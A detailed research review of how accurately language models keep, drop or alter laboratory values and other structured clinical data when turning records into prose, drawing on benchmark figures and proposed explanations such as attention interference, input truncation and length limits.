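
Maliha and Kabir tested many more records, but used a model to do the extraction. A model wrote reports from 1,190 heart records with 11 attributes each. On average, 94.61% of a record's attributes matched when extracted from its report. Only 539 records scored 100%, so 651, or 55%, had at least one mismatch. These scores were measured after a model had corrected the reports, and they allowed a tolerance of 0.5 for numbers.

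The published figures imply that, of the 1,190 records, 539 had no mismatches, 596 had one and 55 had two. A score of 90% or more means at most one mismatch, and 1,135 records reached it. Of these, 539 were perfect, so the other 596 had exactly one mismatch. The average score implies 706 mismatches in total, which leaves 110 for the remaining 55 records. Each of those had at least two, so each had exactly two.

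| Mismatches in the record | Records found | Records expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 539 | About 647 |
| 1 | 596 | About 406 |
| 2 | 55 | About 116 |
| 3 or more | 0 | About 22 |

Far too many records have exactly one mismatch for the errors to be independent. Probably one attribute was mismatched in about half of the records and the others almost never were. This could happen if the model decoded a category wrongly, because it would repeat the mistake for every patient with the same code. The chest pain field is an obvious candidate, since the printed example presents the code for "asymptomatic" as typical angina. The validation results don't list mismatches by attribute, so this is a guess. If it is right, correcting one rule would remove most of the 706 mismatches, and the average of 94.61% would be a poor guide to how the same model would handle a table of laboratory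 results.

The printed example also covers only six of the 11 attributes: age, sex, chest pain, resting blood pressure, cholesterol and fasting blood sugar. It leaves out the resting electrocardiogram, the maximum heart rate, chest pain during exercise and two measurements of the ST segment, which is part of the electrocardiogram trace. The prompt set a length of 50 to 100 words, and the model used more than a third of its words to interpret the results instead of reporting them. For example, it says that the blood pressure of 138 "may contribute to her cardiovascular risk profile", despite the instruction to make no medical assumptions.

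Even so, a typical finished report probably didn't look like this. A report with only six attributes could score at most 55%, unless the extracting model guessed the rest. No record in the study scored below 82%. The figure may show only an excerpt, or a draft from before the correction step.

### Summaries of data from apps

Two studies from 2026 looked at summaries of data from health apps and wearable devices. The data in both is largely structured, but the summaries are meant for readers who don't need every number, so omissions are harder to judge.

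Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, generated 500 artificial one-day records of menstrual health, with fields such as cycle day, sleep, resting heart rate and blood oxygen. GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini each summarized every record for the patient under three prompts, producing 4,500 summaries. To count omissions, the researchers turned each important field into a statement and had another model decide whether the summary implied it.

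With the simplest prompt, 22% of fields counted as omitted for GPT-4o, 18% for Qwen and 26% for Phi. Adding definitions of medical terms and rules about sticking to the record lowered the share to 13% for GPT-4o, made little difference for Qwen (17%) and raised it to 29% for Phi.

These shares probably overstate the loss. Ayadi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can penalise a summary that conveys the information in other words, and they had no human ratings to compare it with. In one example, GPT-4o turns 7.97 hours of sleep into "nearly 8 hours" and a resting heart rate of 65.19 into 65. A strict judge could count either as a lost value, but the decimals would matter to very few patients. Phi tended to explain the data at length instead of restating it, which may partly explain its poor score.

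In the other study, *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) assessed summaries from a cancer care app made by their employer, Careology. Patients use the app to log symptoms, medications, weight, temperature and other measurements, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarised these entries for clinicians. Nineteen participants, including cancer clinicians and physiotherapists, compared the summaries with the patients' data and rated them from 1 to 5. Most ratings were 4 or 5.

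The company also used a Mistral AI model to score 103 summaries for faithfulness. The average was 0.944 out of 1, and 23 summaries (22%) scored below 1. Staff then read those 23. One gave the patient's weight as 93 kg when the data had a different figure. Another described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming, although the patient had already attended it. Several claimed, without enough evidence, that a symptom had improved or resolved.

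Some of the 23 summaries lost marks for breaking a formatting rule, such as the instruction to name the patient in every sentence, so the 22% isn't a rate of wrong values. Ahmad and colleagues are inconsistent about how many did. They first attribute most of the failures to subtle factual errors and unsupported inferences, with broken instructions as a smaller group, but later call broken instructions the most common cause. The judge also seems to have made at least one mistake. It marked a summary down for dating an assessment to 21 November when the data had 21 November 2025, which appears to be the same day.

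The completeness score has a similar weakness. It averaged 0.860 and some summaries scored zero, but the staff who read the low-scoring summaries found that the main problem was again the missing name. Some apparent errors came from the input. Clinicians gave low marks for errors in drug doses, but the model had never received the medication data they expected to see.

Longer summaries scored higher for completeness (correlation about 0.4) but very slightly lower for faithfulness (about −0.1). Asking for more text may therefore recover some omitted details, but there is no sign here that it makes the details more accurate.

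### Long notes

The most detailed evidence on long records comes from a study of prose notes rather than tables. Liu and colleagues collected all the notes in two versions of MIMIC and removed exact duplicates, which left 4.6 million notes with 1.4 billion words. They had three small open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral 0.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters) rewrite every note twice, once as a whole and once in chunks of about 150 words.

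The researchers asked the models for "a diverse paraphrase" in high-quality English, in the style of clinical notes. Unlike the researchers in the Yonsei and Regensburg studies, they didn't tell the models to keep every value, so some of the loss may be due to the prompt.

The team fact-checked 25 notes, for Llama and Mistral only. Ten were radiology reports and 15 were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a hospital stay. Five of the discharge summaries had more than 2,000 words, and the figures for chunks cover only those five. The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of claims by the share that the original didn't support.

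| Model and notes | Precision | Recall | Claims per rewritten note | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 25 notes, rewritten whole | 0.903 | 0.587 | 68 | About 7 |
| Llama, 5 long notes, rewritten whole | 0.904 | 0.309 | 101 | About 10 |
| Llama, 5 long notes, in chunks | 0.868 | 0.794 | 297 | About 39 |
| Mistral, all 25 notes, rewritten whole | 0.972 | 0.812 | 105 | About 3 |
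| Mistral, 5 long notes, rewritten whole | 0.959 | 0.719 | 186 | About 8 |
| Mistral, 5 long notes, in chunks | 0.938 | 0.779 | 251 | About 16 |

When Llama rewrote a long note in one go, it kept less than a third of the facts. Most of what it did write was correct, so checking only the rewritten text against the original would have revealed few problems. The output limit doesn't explain the loss, because the team allowed at least 8,000 tokens for notes of this length. Removing the five long notes from the average leaves a recall of about 0.66 for the other 20, so Llama lost about a third of the facts in those too.

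Rewriting in chunks raised Llama's recall on the long notes from 0.309 to 0.794, while precision fell from 0.904 to 0.868. Because the chunked versions contain three times as many claims, the number of unsupported claims per note rose about fourfold, from 10 to 39. Part of the gain in recall came from writing more. Across the whole collection, Llama's chunked versions average 482 words per note, compared with about 300 in the originals and 260 when it rewrote whole notes.

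Mistral is about the same size as Llama but did much better, with a recall of 0.719 on the long notes. Using chunks raised its recall only to 0.779 and doubled the number of unsupported claims, so a finding about one small model may not apply to another. With only five long notes, a single unusual one could shift any of these averages considerably.

In an earlier study, *Rephrasing Electronic Health Records for Pretraining Clinical Language Models*, Liu and Nguyen (2024) cut notes into chunks of about 300 tokens because, they report, rewriting more than that at once tends to lose information. They took this finding from work by Maini and colleagues (2024) on web text and didn't test it themselves. Nobody seems to have checked whether it holds for laboratory tables. If it does, and a result takes about ten tokens, the limit would be around 30 results at a time.

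### Which facts the rewritten notes got wrong

The recall and precision figures combine all kinds of facts, so they can't show whether laboratory values fared better or worse than diagnoses or family history. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from a larger sample of about 6,000 notes, in which they used software to compare the medical terms in the original and rewritten versions. "Laboratory or test result" was among the ten kinds of term that each model most often added, and it wasn't among the ten that any model most often left out. However, the software doesn't compare numbers, so it wouldn't catch a rewritten note that mentions a potassium level but gives the wrong value.

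A team member with a background in medical informatics read a sample of the output and sorted the errors by type. Misinterpretation of the clinical context was the most common, followed by wrong measurements, confusion about time and invented claims. The team lists 18 false claims, nine of them misinterpretations and three of each other type. The researchers picked these as illustrations, so the counts aren't error rates.

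Two of the three wrong measurements are the mix-ups of blood pressure and respiration rate described in the previous section. The third is the rewritten text's figure for alcohol, about one to two drinks a day. In the original, that figure is in the kind of brackets that MIMIC uses for details removed to protect privacy, so the model seems to have filled a gap with a plausible number.

One of the invented claims also arose from a laboratory test. The patient had anaemia and a blood test of iron binding, and the model wrote that iron supplements had treated the anaemia, but the original records no such treatment. A count of errors in laboratory values would not include this claim, because no value is wrong. The claim would still mislead a doctor deciding whether to prescribe iron.

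Some of the labels are debatable. The reviewer marked "vital signs were stable" as false because the patient's white cell count was high, but a white cell count isn't a vital sign. Because there was only one reviewer, the categories are best treated as a rough guide to what goes wrong.

### Leading models and long records

All the rewriting models in that study are small, and larger ones may well lose less. Liu and colleagues also tried two somewhat larger open models, Gemma 2 and Mixtral, and found no substantial difference. But they judged these models by how well prediction models performed on the text, and didn't check its facts.

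The nearest evidence on leading models comes from *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark built on the records of artificial patients over time. It tested Google's Gemini 3.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which both now have successors. With the best prompt, Gemini left out 50% of the clinically relevant findings when it summarised a patient's whole record, and Opus left out 45%. Across all the models, the figure ranged from 45% to 62%. When summarising the record for one medical specialty, the models left out 47% to 79%.

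Invented findings were very rare by comparison. Gemini's hallucination rate was 0.2% for whole-patient summaries and 0.6% for specialty summaries, while Opus's rates were 0.1% and 3.8%. Leading models seem to show a more extreme version of the small models' pattern on long notes, with few false statements and many omissions.

The omission rates are for summaries, and they depend on which findings the benchmark's designers counted as relevant. They don't show that Gemini or Opus would omit half of the values if asked for a complete account of a table.

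However, clinicians regard many of the omissions in such texts as real faults. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of software that searches for missing information, two clinicians reviewed model-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. The software flagged ten possible omissions per summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. In 24 of the 25 summaries, they agreed on at least one omission.

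The clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary, so there may have been more omissions that nobody checked. But they also disagreed on half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed: of 5.6 per summary, both confirmed only 2.8. A second program, which used the small model GPT-5-mini to find omissions, found only 3.3 per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, and 0.7 that both did. The number of omissions a study reports therefore depends heavily on the search method.

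The same imbalance appears when models produce a list from structured input. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested models on medication data in the FHIR format. For every combination of model and input layout, average precision was higher than average recall, so the models missed drugs more often than they listed wrong ones. The test didn't involve laboratory values, and a drug list is simpler than a paragraph of prose, but the result suggests that omissions don't arise only when a model writes full sentences.

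None of these studies measures how often a leading model loses or changes values when given 300 dated laboratory results. The tests that compare individual values with a table use at most about 20 items per patient, and mostly small or old models. The tests with long records and newer models evaluate summaries, and count findings or drugs instead of laboratory values. Finding the rate for 300 results would require a new experiment, and neither the 0.4% from Yonsei nor the 45% from *Synthetic Hospital* is a sound substitute.

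## Why do models drop or change values?

Some values are missing because the program that prepares the language model's input leaves them out. Others reach the model, which omits or alters them while writing. Searching the input for a missing value shows which happened. If a potassium of 5.9 isn't in the input, using a better model would not fix the omission.

Researchers have described the cuts to the input in detail. They are less certain about what goes wrong while the model writes, because most of the relevant experiments used word lists, arithmetic problems or vital signs instead of laboratory tables.

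### Cuts to the input

Patients' electronic records now routinely exceed 100,000 tokens, according to *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). Many projects therefore shorten the records before giving them to a model, and laboratory results are an obvious thing to cut because there are so many.

Lin, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to predict diagnoses from the same 6,739 patients' records that Hegselmann and colleagues used. A patient can have more than 10,000 events, and measurements are the most common type. To decide which types of event to keep, the researchers trained a simple prediction model on each type separately. Measurements, diagnoses and procedures predicted best, but the researchers left out measurements because they took up too much space.

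This may be a reasonable tradeoff for predicting a diagnosis. But a paraphrase of the same input would contain no laboratory results, so its value recall against the hospital's record would be zero.

Other projects keep only some of the laboratory tests. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a template that includes at most 25 tests per hospital stay and gives priority to abnormal values. The example record has only five tests, so all of them would be kept. A record with 40 tests would lose 15, most of them probably normal.

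In one version, the template's output and extracts from the doctors' notes share a limit of 3,000 characters. If the combined text is too long, the program goes through a fixed list of sections and keeps each one that still fits. Laboratory results come last on that list, and the notes' "Pertinent Results" section, which can also contain laboratory values, isn't on it. The program generally keeps or drops whole sections, so a patient's results tend to be kept or lost together.

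The crudest method is to cut the text at a fixed length. For a set of medical calculations, Lin and colleagues limited the patient's note and the question to a combined 2,048 tokens. Such a cut ignores the content, so it can remove a creatinine value that the calculation needs.

A model that has only part of a record may still produce a coherent answer, which makes the missing data hard to notice (*MedBeads*, 2026).

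### How an output limit caps value recall

Suppose a patient has had 20 different tests, each drawn 12 times. That makes 240 values. At about 10 tokens each, a text needs 2,400 tokens to state them all. A text of 500 tokens has room for about 50, so its value recall can't exceed 50/240, or about 21%, however good the model is. In general:

Highest possible value recall = L ÷ (t × n), up to a maximum of 1

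L is the output limit in tokens, t is the number of tokens per value, and n is the number of values in the record.

Real prose usually falls below this ceiling because it also uses tokens for connecting words and interpretation. A denser style raises the ceiling. If the text uses 10 tokens for each test's name and unit and then lists the 12 numbers at about four tokens each, one test takes 58 tokens and the whole record takes 1,160. A 500-token text could then hold about 43% of the values, but without their dates.

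Current leading models can write far more than 2,400 tokens in one response, so the limit that matters for a record of this size is usually one a person has set, either in the instruction ("one paragraph") or in the software, to save time and money. Lin and colleagues, for example, capped their model's answers at 1,500 tokens, which would leave room for about 150 of the 240 values.

Reaching the output limit causes different omissions from writing to a requested length. At the limit, the text breaks off, often mid-sentence, and most APIs return a code that marks it as incomplete. If the model was working through the record from oldest to newest, the missing values are the most recent ones, which are often the ones a doctor needs most.

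When a model is told to write something short, it normally finishes its last sentence, and the omissions can be anywhere in the text. No code marks the text as incomplete, so the missing facts can only be found by comparing it with the record. Raising the length limit fixes text that was cut off, but it may not restore facts the model left out of a finished text. When Llama rewrote whole long notes, it left out more than two thirds of the facts even though it had plenty of room.

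### Finding one value and comparing several

Most models can find a single value in a short record when asked for it, but they are less reliable when the answer depends on several values.

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, measured this difference with a benchmark called ClinicNumRobBench. They took the vital signs of 200 emergency patients from MIMIC, with between one and 50 sets of measurements per patient, and wrote four kinds of question:

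- Retrieval: what was the heart rate at a given time?
- Arithmetic: what was the mean arterial pressure, which follows from the two blood pressure readings?
- Comparison: when was the temperature highest, or when did it first cross a threshold?
- Aggregation: how many times did the patient have a fast heart rate?

Each record comes in three forms: a structured list, sentences from one fixed template, and sentences modelled on real clinical notes. The researchers report 1,624 questions in total, but their counts for the four kinds of question add up to 1,424.

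Most of the 17 models tested scored above 85% on retrieval, but some scored below 15% on comparison or aggregation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the strongest models, first with the structured list and then with the note-style text.

| Model | Retrieval | Arithmetic | Comparison | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 93.5 | 86.7 / 72.2 | 78.6 / 62.2 |
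| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 / 96.3 | 96.7 / 92.5 | 95.3 / 83.0 | 82.6 / 71.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 100 / 87.9 | 97.2 / 94.3 | 94.3 / 77.3 | 76.6 / 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 96.3 | 96.0 / 92.2 | 93.7 / 79.4 | 73.6 / 61.7 |

GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4.1-mini on comparison and aggregation, so a newer model isn't always better at these tasks. Models stronger than the four tested are now available and may well score higher.

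The weaker skills matter because summaries of laboratory results describe many trends, which a model could get wrong even if it copied every number correctly. "Potassium was 5.9" requires only retrieval, but "creatinine peaked on day 4" requires the model to compare every creatinine value and keep track of the dates, and "potassium was above 5.5 on three occasions" requires it to count.

Small error rates also compound across a summary. If a summary contains five statements as difficult as the comparison questions, and errors are independent, a model that gets 95.3% of such statements right will produce an error-free summary about 79% of the time. A model that gets 86.7% right will do so about 49% of the time. This calculation probably overstates the risk for a simple statement such as "creatinine rose from 1.2 to 1.6", which involves only two values.

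Nguyen and colleagues report that nearly all the models had the most trouble finding the first reading below a threshold, which a model needs to do to write a sentence such as "haemoglobin fell below 8 on day 3". The best models show a different pattern in the detailed scores. With the template text, GPT-4.1-mini answered all of those questions correctly but found the time of the highest or lowest reading in only about 91% of cases. Ties may explain part of that gap, since a patient can reach the same highest heart rate twice.

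Extra training on medical text often made the scores worse. With the structured list, MedGemma answered 1.6% of the comparison questions correctly, compared with 63.5% for Gemma, the general model it came from. MedGemma's low score may be partly due to answers in the wrong format, because the benchmark accepts only an exact date and time. MediPhi scored 22% on arithmetic and its base model scored 75.8%, but the base model ran in a reasoning mode, so medical training may not account for the whole difference. One exception was Huatuo-o1, whose medical training included worked reasoning. It scored 49.6% on comparison, while its base model, Llama 3.1, scored 18.4%.

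The form of the text also mattered. Switching from the structured list to the fixed template made little difference for the strongest models, so full sentences alone are not a problem. The note-style text lowered nearly all their scores, by 10 to 17 points for comparison and aggregation. It is also at least twice as long on average, at 1,480 tokens, so length may account for some of the drop. When the researchers checked 100 note-style texts by hand, only 96% were correct. For three of the four models in the table, retrieval dropped by less than four points, so errors in the texts could explain that drop.

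Retrieval can be harder with actual tables. In *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen tested 20 models on questions about structured patient records. In two retrieval tasks on artificial patients, Gemini 2.5 scored 98% and 58%, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% and 51%. None of the nine medical models scored above 16% on either task. The near-perfect retrieval scores in ClinicNumRobBench therefore depend partly on its simple questions, which each name one vital sign and one time.

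### Similar rows compete for attention

The records in ClinicNumRobBench are short. A longer record makes retrieval harder because of the way language models look up information.

To produce the next token, a model gives each token in its input a score for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the information according to those weights. This is called attention. In a simplified version with one relevant row, which has the score S, and N other rows with the scores Z₁ to Z_N, the weight of the relevant row is:

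Weight = eˢ ÷ (eˢ + e^Z₁ + … + e^Z_N)

Suppose the right row scores 5 and every other row scores 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the right row gets 93% of the weight when there are 11 other rows, but only 38% when there are 239. Real models perform many such calculations in parallel and in sequence, and can learn to give irrelevant rows much lower scores, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, add that the other scores vary. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that one of them scores very high by chance. From this they derive a ceiling on accuracy, which in simplified notation is:

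Accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × qᴺ

Here a is the model's accuracy when it misses the right row, for example by guessing, and q is the probability that a given competitor does not draw away too much attention. If q is 0.999 and a is zero, accuracy is at most 99% with 11 competitors and 79% with 239. To keep accuracy constant, the right row's lead would have to grow roughly with √(log N). N includes only rows similar enough to compete, so a long passage about something else may do little harm.

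The proof assumes that the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that everything depends on a single attention step. Ghaffari and colleagues call it a stress test and don't claim that it explains every failure. In one experiment, they hid a fact among sentences from a novel, along with decoys that gave other values in the same wording. GPT-4o found the right value less often as the text grew. In another, they tested three models on text of fixed length and varied the decoys. Decoys in the same format as the target reduced accuracy the most, and a laboratory table consists almost entirely of rows in the same format.

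### Position in the input

In 2023, *Lost in the Middle* reported that language models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle. Newer models still show the effect in some conditions.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed a target problem from school mathematics either at the end or in the middle of a long text made up of similar problems, with or without their solutions. The table gives the percentage of target problems that each of five of their nine models solved.

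| Model | 64,000 tokens, other problems solved: end / middle | 8,000 tokens, other problems unsolved: end / middle |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash (older) | 96 / 8 | 98 / 22 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 / 68 | 100 / 44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 / 96 | 100 / 68 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 / 96 | 98 / 78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 / 98 | 100 / 64 |

Three of the four newer models had almost no trouble with the longer text, but all four did worse when the target problem was in the middle of the shorter one, where the other problems came without solutions. Each figure is based on only 50 problems. The test with the shorter text may also be partly unfair, because a model may answer one of the other unsolved problems instead of the target. When the researchers put a second copy of the target problem at the end, all nine models did about as well as when it was only at the end.

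Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. The equivalent in a laboratory table would be reporting a real number from a neighbouring row, a familiar kind of mistake in clinical text.

Studies of patient records also suggest that models do worse with longer inputs, but the results are harder to interpret. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) found that models made less accurate decisions and less use of the relevant evidence when patients had longer histories. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on records of 1,420 to 26,739 tokens. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters lost little accuracy on the longer records, while a model with seven billion lost a lot. In both studies, however, the longer records belonged to different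 patients, whose cases may have been more complicated, a limitation the Finnish team acknowledges.

### Repeated tests that differ only in time

A hospital patient may have a creatinine test every morning. The resulting rows have the same name and unit and often similar values, so only the time distinguishes them.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested a simplified version of this problem. They gave models a list of updates to 46 categories, in mixed order. Each category received 3 to 400 updates. The values were words, so "visual art" might be Pollock at one point and Basquiat later. The model then had to give the latest value for each category.

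Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so it dropped about as much between 4 and 8 updates as between 40 and 80. In most errors, the model gave an earlier value from the same category. Accuracy also fell when the researchers kept the input length constant, so length alone can't explain the decline. Telling the model to ignore the earlier values helped only slightly. When the updates came in strict sequence instead of random order, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to a number of updates that varied by model, then dropped abruptly.

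*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) used a similar test on 39 models, asking for either the first or the latest value. With 300 values per category, average accuracy was about 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. All 39 models did better overall with the first value. In the example record, this kind of error would give yesterday's creatinine of 1.2 as current and hide the rise to 1.6.

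When models got the latest value wrong, they gave another value from the same category in 56% of cases, no value in 43%, and a value that wasn't in the input in only 0.2%. If models make the same errors with laboratory tables, then in long series they should mainly report values from the wrong date or omit them, and very rarely invent them.

Models differ widely. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 for first values and 170 for latest values, whereas OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22. Wang and Sun found that larger models do better on the latest value, but in Chattaraj and Raj's larger sample, model size explained only 6% of the variation, which could be chance.

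These experiments are more extreme than most laboratory records. A list with 300 values in each of 46 categories has 13,800 entries, while a patient with 20 tests repeated over 12 draws has 240. With only a few updates per category, the medium and large models in Wang and Sun's study made no errors. Hourly heart rates for an intensive-care patient would pass 300 values in under two weeks, but a daily blood test would take most of a year to reach that number.

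In another respect a paraphrase is harder, because it has to give every value in the series with its date. That may require the model to find, say, the second-to-last creatinine. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that language models struggle to locate the last few items in a list, even though people find this easy.

### Numbers as tokens

A tokenizer can split numbers in ways that look arbitrary. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) work with payment data at Visa. Their program changes 3.125 to the whole number 3125, which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "312" and "5". They note that this way of writing numbers doesn't explicitly preserve their order.

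By the same rule, a platelet count of 312 and a ferritin (an iron-storage protein) of 3125 begin with the same token. After writing "312", a model can change the value tenfold by adding or omitting one token. The values 5.9 and 59 may also differ by a single token, the decimal point.

Tokenization may cause some wrong laboratory values, but this is conjecture, because none of the experiments described here changed the tokenizer and counted the errors. Some evidence suggests that the effect is small when a model only has to copy. Llama 3.3 70B, which belongs to the same family and splits numbers in the same way, answered at least 99.6% of Nguyen and colleagues' retrieval questions correctly with both the structured list and the template text. Tokenization may matter more when a model has to compare the sizes of numbers, although Dou and colleagues found signs that their model had learned an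 order for ranges of dollar amounts.

### Copying a value and matching it to its test

Some parts of language models specialise in copying. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) describes induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the text the model has just produced and make the token that followed it more likely. If the model has just written "The potassium is" and the input contains "The potassium is 5.9", an induction head makes "5" more likely to come next.

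When a record contains 12 potassium results, the same label precedes 12 different numbers, so the model must also use the date to pick the right one. This would explain why models confuse values in long series, but it is an inference from how attention heads work. The experiments on copying used names and short sequences rather than laboratory tables.

Small models also seem to copy numbers without much regard for whether they are correct. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), researchers placed a wrong number where models with one to three billion parameters expected the result of a calculation. The models repeated it in roughly 87% to 95% of cases, but much less often when the number stood alone, without words that presented it as the answer. Such copying is mostly an advantage in a paraphrase, since a faithful text should repeat even an implausible value. But the result also shows that the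 surrounding words strongly affect which number a small model picks.

A model also has to track which value belongs to which test, a task researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they identify an item by combining its position in the sequence, the word that goes with it, and a direct pointer to the item. Position worked well at the beginning and end of the input but became unreliable in the middle. When a laboratory test is repeated, the accompanying word, such as "creatinine", is the same in every row, so it can't make up for an unreliable position. This too is an inference, because none of the study's ten tasks involved repeated test results.

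More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues cut some of the text around the numbers by shortening "heart rate" to "hr", leaving out the units, or doing both. They then repeated the counting questions. With both changes, Phi-3.5-mini fell from 59.7% to 44.8%, and the smaller Gemma model from 43.8% to 30.8%. GPT-4.1-mini lost only three points, and one medical model, UltraMedical, improved from 30.9% to 36.8%. Changing the punctuation or the order of the measurements made little difference.

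The researchers suggest that full names and units help a model match each number to the right vital sign. In the experiment, removing them makes most models count less accurately, but this doesn't show that mismatched numbers are the reason. The suggestion is consistent with the rewritten notes described earlier, in which shorthand seems to have led models to report a respiratory rate as a blood pressure.

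### Can a familiar value displace the true one?

A language model generates likely text, and some values are much more common than others. Sodium is often 140, and a normal temperature is often 37.0 °C. A model might write 140 where the record has 149 because "sodium 140" appeared more often in its training data.

Models may plausibly change rare values to more common ones, but no published experiment seems to have tested this for laboratory values. One scribe note recorded an HbA1c of 7.7% as 7.0%, which would fit this explanation, but the program worked from audio and may have transcribed the number wrongly. A simple, direct test would be to give a model the same table twice, once with common values and once with rare but possible ones, and see whether it makes more errors with the rare ones.

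Indirect evidence suggests that models rarely replace a recorded value with a familiar one from training. The familiar value would usually be absent from the input, and Chattaraj and Raj found that values absent from the input made up less than 1% of errors. Their values were words, though, all equally ordinary members of their categories. The small models in *The Readout Shortcut* readily copied unfamiliar wrong numbers, so they didn't simply default to familiar ones. The risk is probably greatest where the record is missing a value, because the model then has no true value to copy.

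### How instructions and training shape the prose

A model that can reproduce every value may still drop or change some because the instruction or its training favours a different kind of text.

The instructions sometimes conflict. Maliha and Kabir set a limit of 50 to 100 words, and their printed report covers only six of the 11 variables. The limit became a problem only once the model started to interpret the values. A template sentence such as "The potassium is 5.9 mmol/L" has five words, so all 11 variables would have fitted into about 55.

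Yoon and colleagues explicitly asked for every value in their prompt, which may partly explain their high recall, but they didn't test the prompt without that instruction. In the menstrual health study, stricter prompt rules reduced omissions for GPT-4o but not for Phi.

Training text may also lead models to drop values. Doctors often write "electrolytes normal" instead of listing four numbers, and medical articles discuss what results mean more than they list them. A model trained on such text might write the same way. This is also conjecture, and confirming it would require comparing models trained on different texts.

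There is better evidence on what rewards do. Lin and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. For each patient, the model wrote several explanations, each ending in a prediction, and the program rewarded only correct predictions. Training then reinforced the answers that did better than the rest of their group:

Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

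The training formula gives an explanation that cites ten findings the same advantage as one that cites none, provided both end in the right prediction, so it does not favour keeping the details. For all four diseases in the study, the model's explanations became much shorter than those of a version that had first learned from a few hundred worked examples per disease.

The shorter explanations didn't consistently make the predictions worse. The model trained only on rewards was slightly more accurate for heart attacks and pancreatic cancer and less accurate for high cholesterol and high blood pressure. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not have noticed that the explanations had lost the clinical details.

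However, these were explanations of a diagnosis rather than paraphrases, and other rewards could have the opposite effect. When GPT-4o compared the two models' explanations, it preferred those of the model with the worked examples for all four diseases. A developer who used such judgements as the reward might get longer texts, but these would not necessarily contain more correct laboratory values, because the judging criteria were relevance, plausibility, clarity and sound reasoning, not completeness.

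## What happens to prediction models that read the paraphrase?

When the prose goes to a prediction model instead of a reader, people usually notice lost values only if the predictions get worse. In several experiments the predictions held up well, and in one they improved, although the text had lost most of the record.

### From record to prediction

In a typical system, a template or a language model turns the record into text, and an embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers. A small prediction model, such as a logistic regression, then estimates a risk from those numbers. Some systems skip the embedding and instead give a language model the text with a question such as "Will this patient die in hospital?"

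A value that changes in the first step reaches the predictor as noise. Suppose that creatinine varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/dL, and the paraphrase adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. A linear model that predicts from creatinine alone will then learn only a fraction of its true effect:

Fraction learned = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8

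An omission causes a different problem, because the predictor can't distinguish a value the paraphrase dropped from a test nobody ordered. If a paraphrase of the example record leaves out the troponin, the patient looks like someone whose doctors never suspected heart damage. In fact, they ordered the test because they did suspect it, and the result was reassuring.

Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi (2025), in *Mind the data gap*, tested how language models handle missing laboratory results. They gave ten models the latest results of up to 29 laboratory tests for patients in MIMIC and asked for the risk of death, a long stay and readmission. One version of the text left out the tests a patient hadn't had, and another listed them as "not measured during observation window". A logistic regression predicted better when its inputs included which tests were missing, so the gaps carry information.

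Labelling the gaps and telling the language models to reason about them had inconsistent effects. It shifted Qwen 3 14B's mortality predictions by more than 16% and made its stated probabilities match the actual outcomes less well, while some other models improved. Larger models tended to benefit more, but that trend was not statistically significant. The experiment suggests that a false "not measured" can change a prediction, but it doesn't measure the harm from false gaps because all the gaps in it were real.

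### Model-written text against templates

In *TabLLM*, Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of ways to turn tables into text for prediction. They used nine public datasets with 4 to 20 columns each, including one on diabetes and one on heart disease. The language model T0 read each row as text and answered a question about it, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers varied the number of training examples from none to the full dataset.

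The researchers devised nine serializations and ran eight of them on these datasets. Two were templates. Language models wrote three others: a small model received one column at a time, T0 received two at a time, and GPT-3 received the whole row. The last three were lists the researchers had deliberately damaged by removing the column names, attaching each value to the wrong name, or swapping the values within each column.

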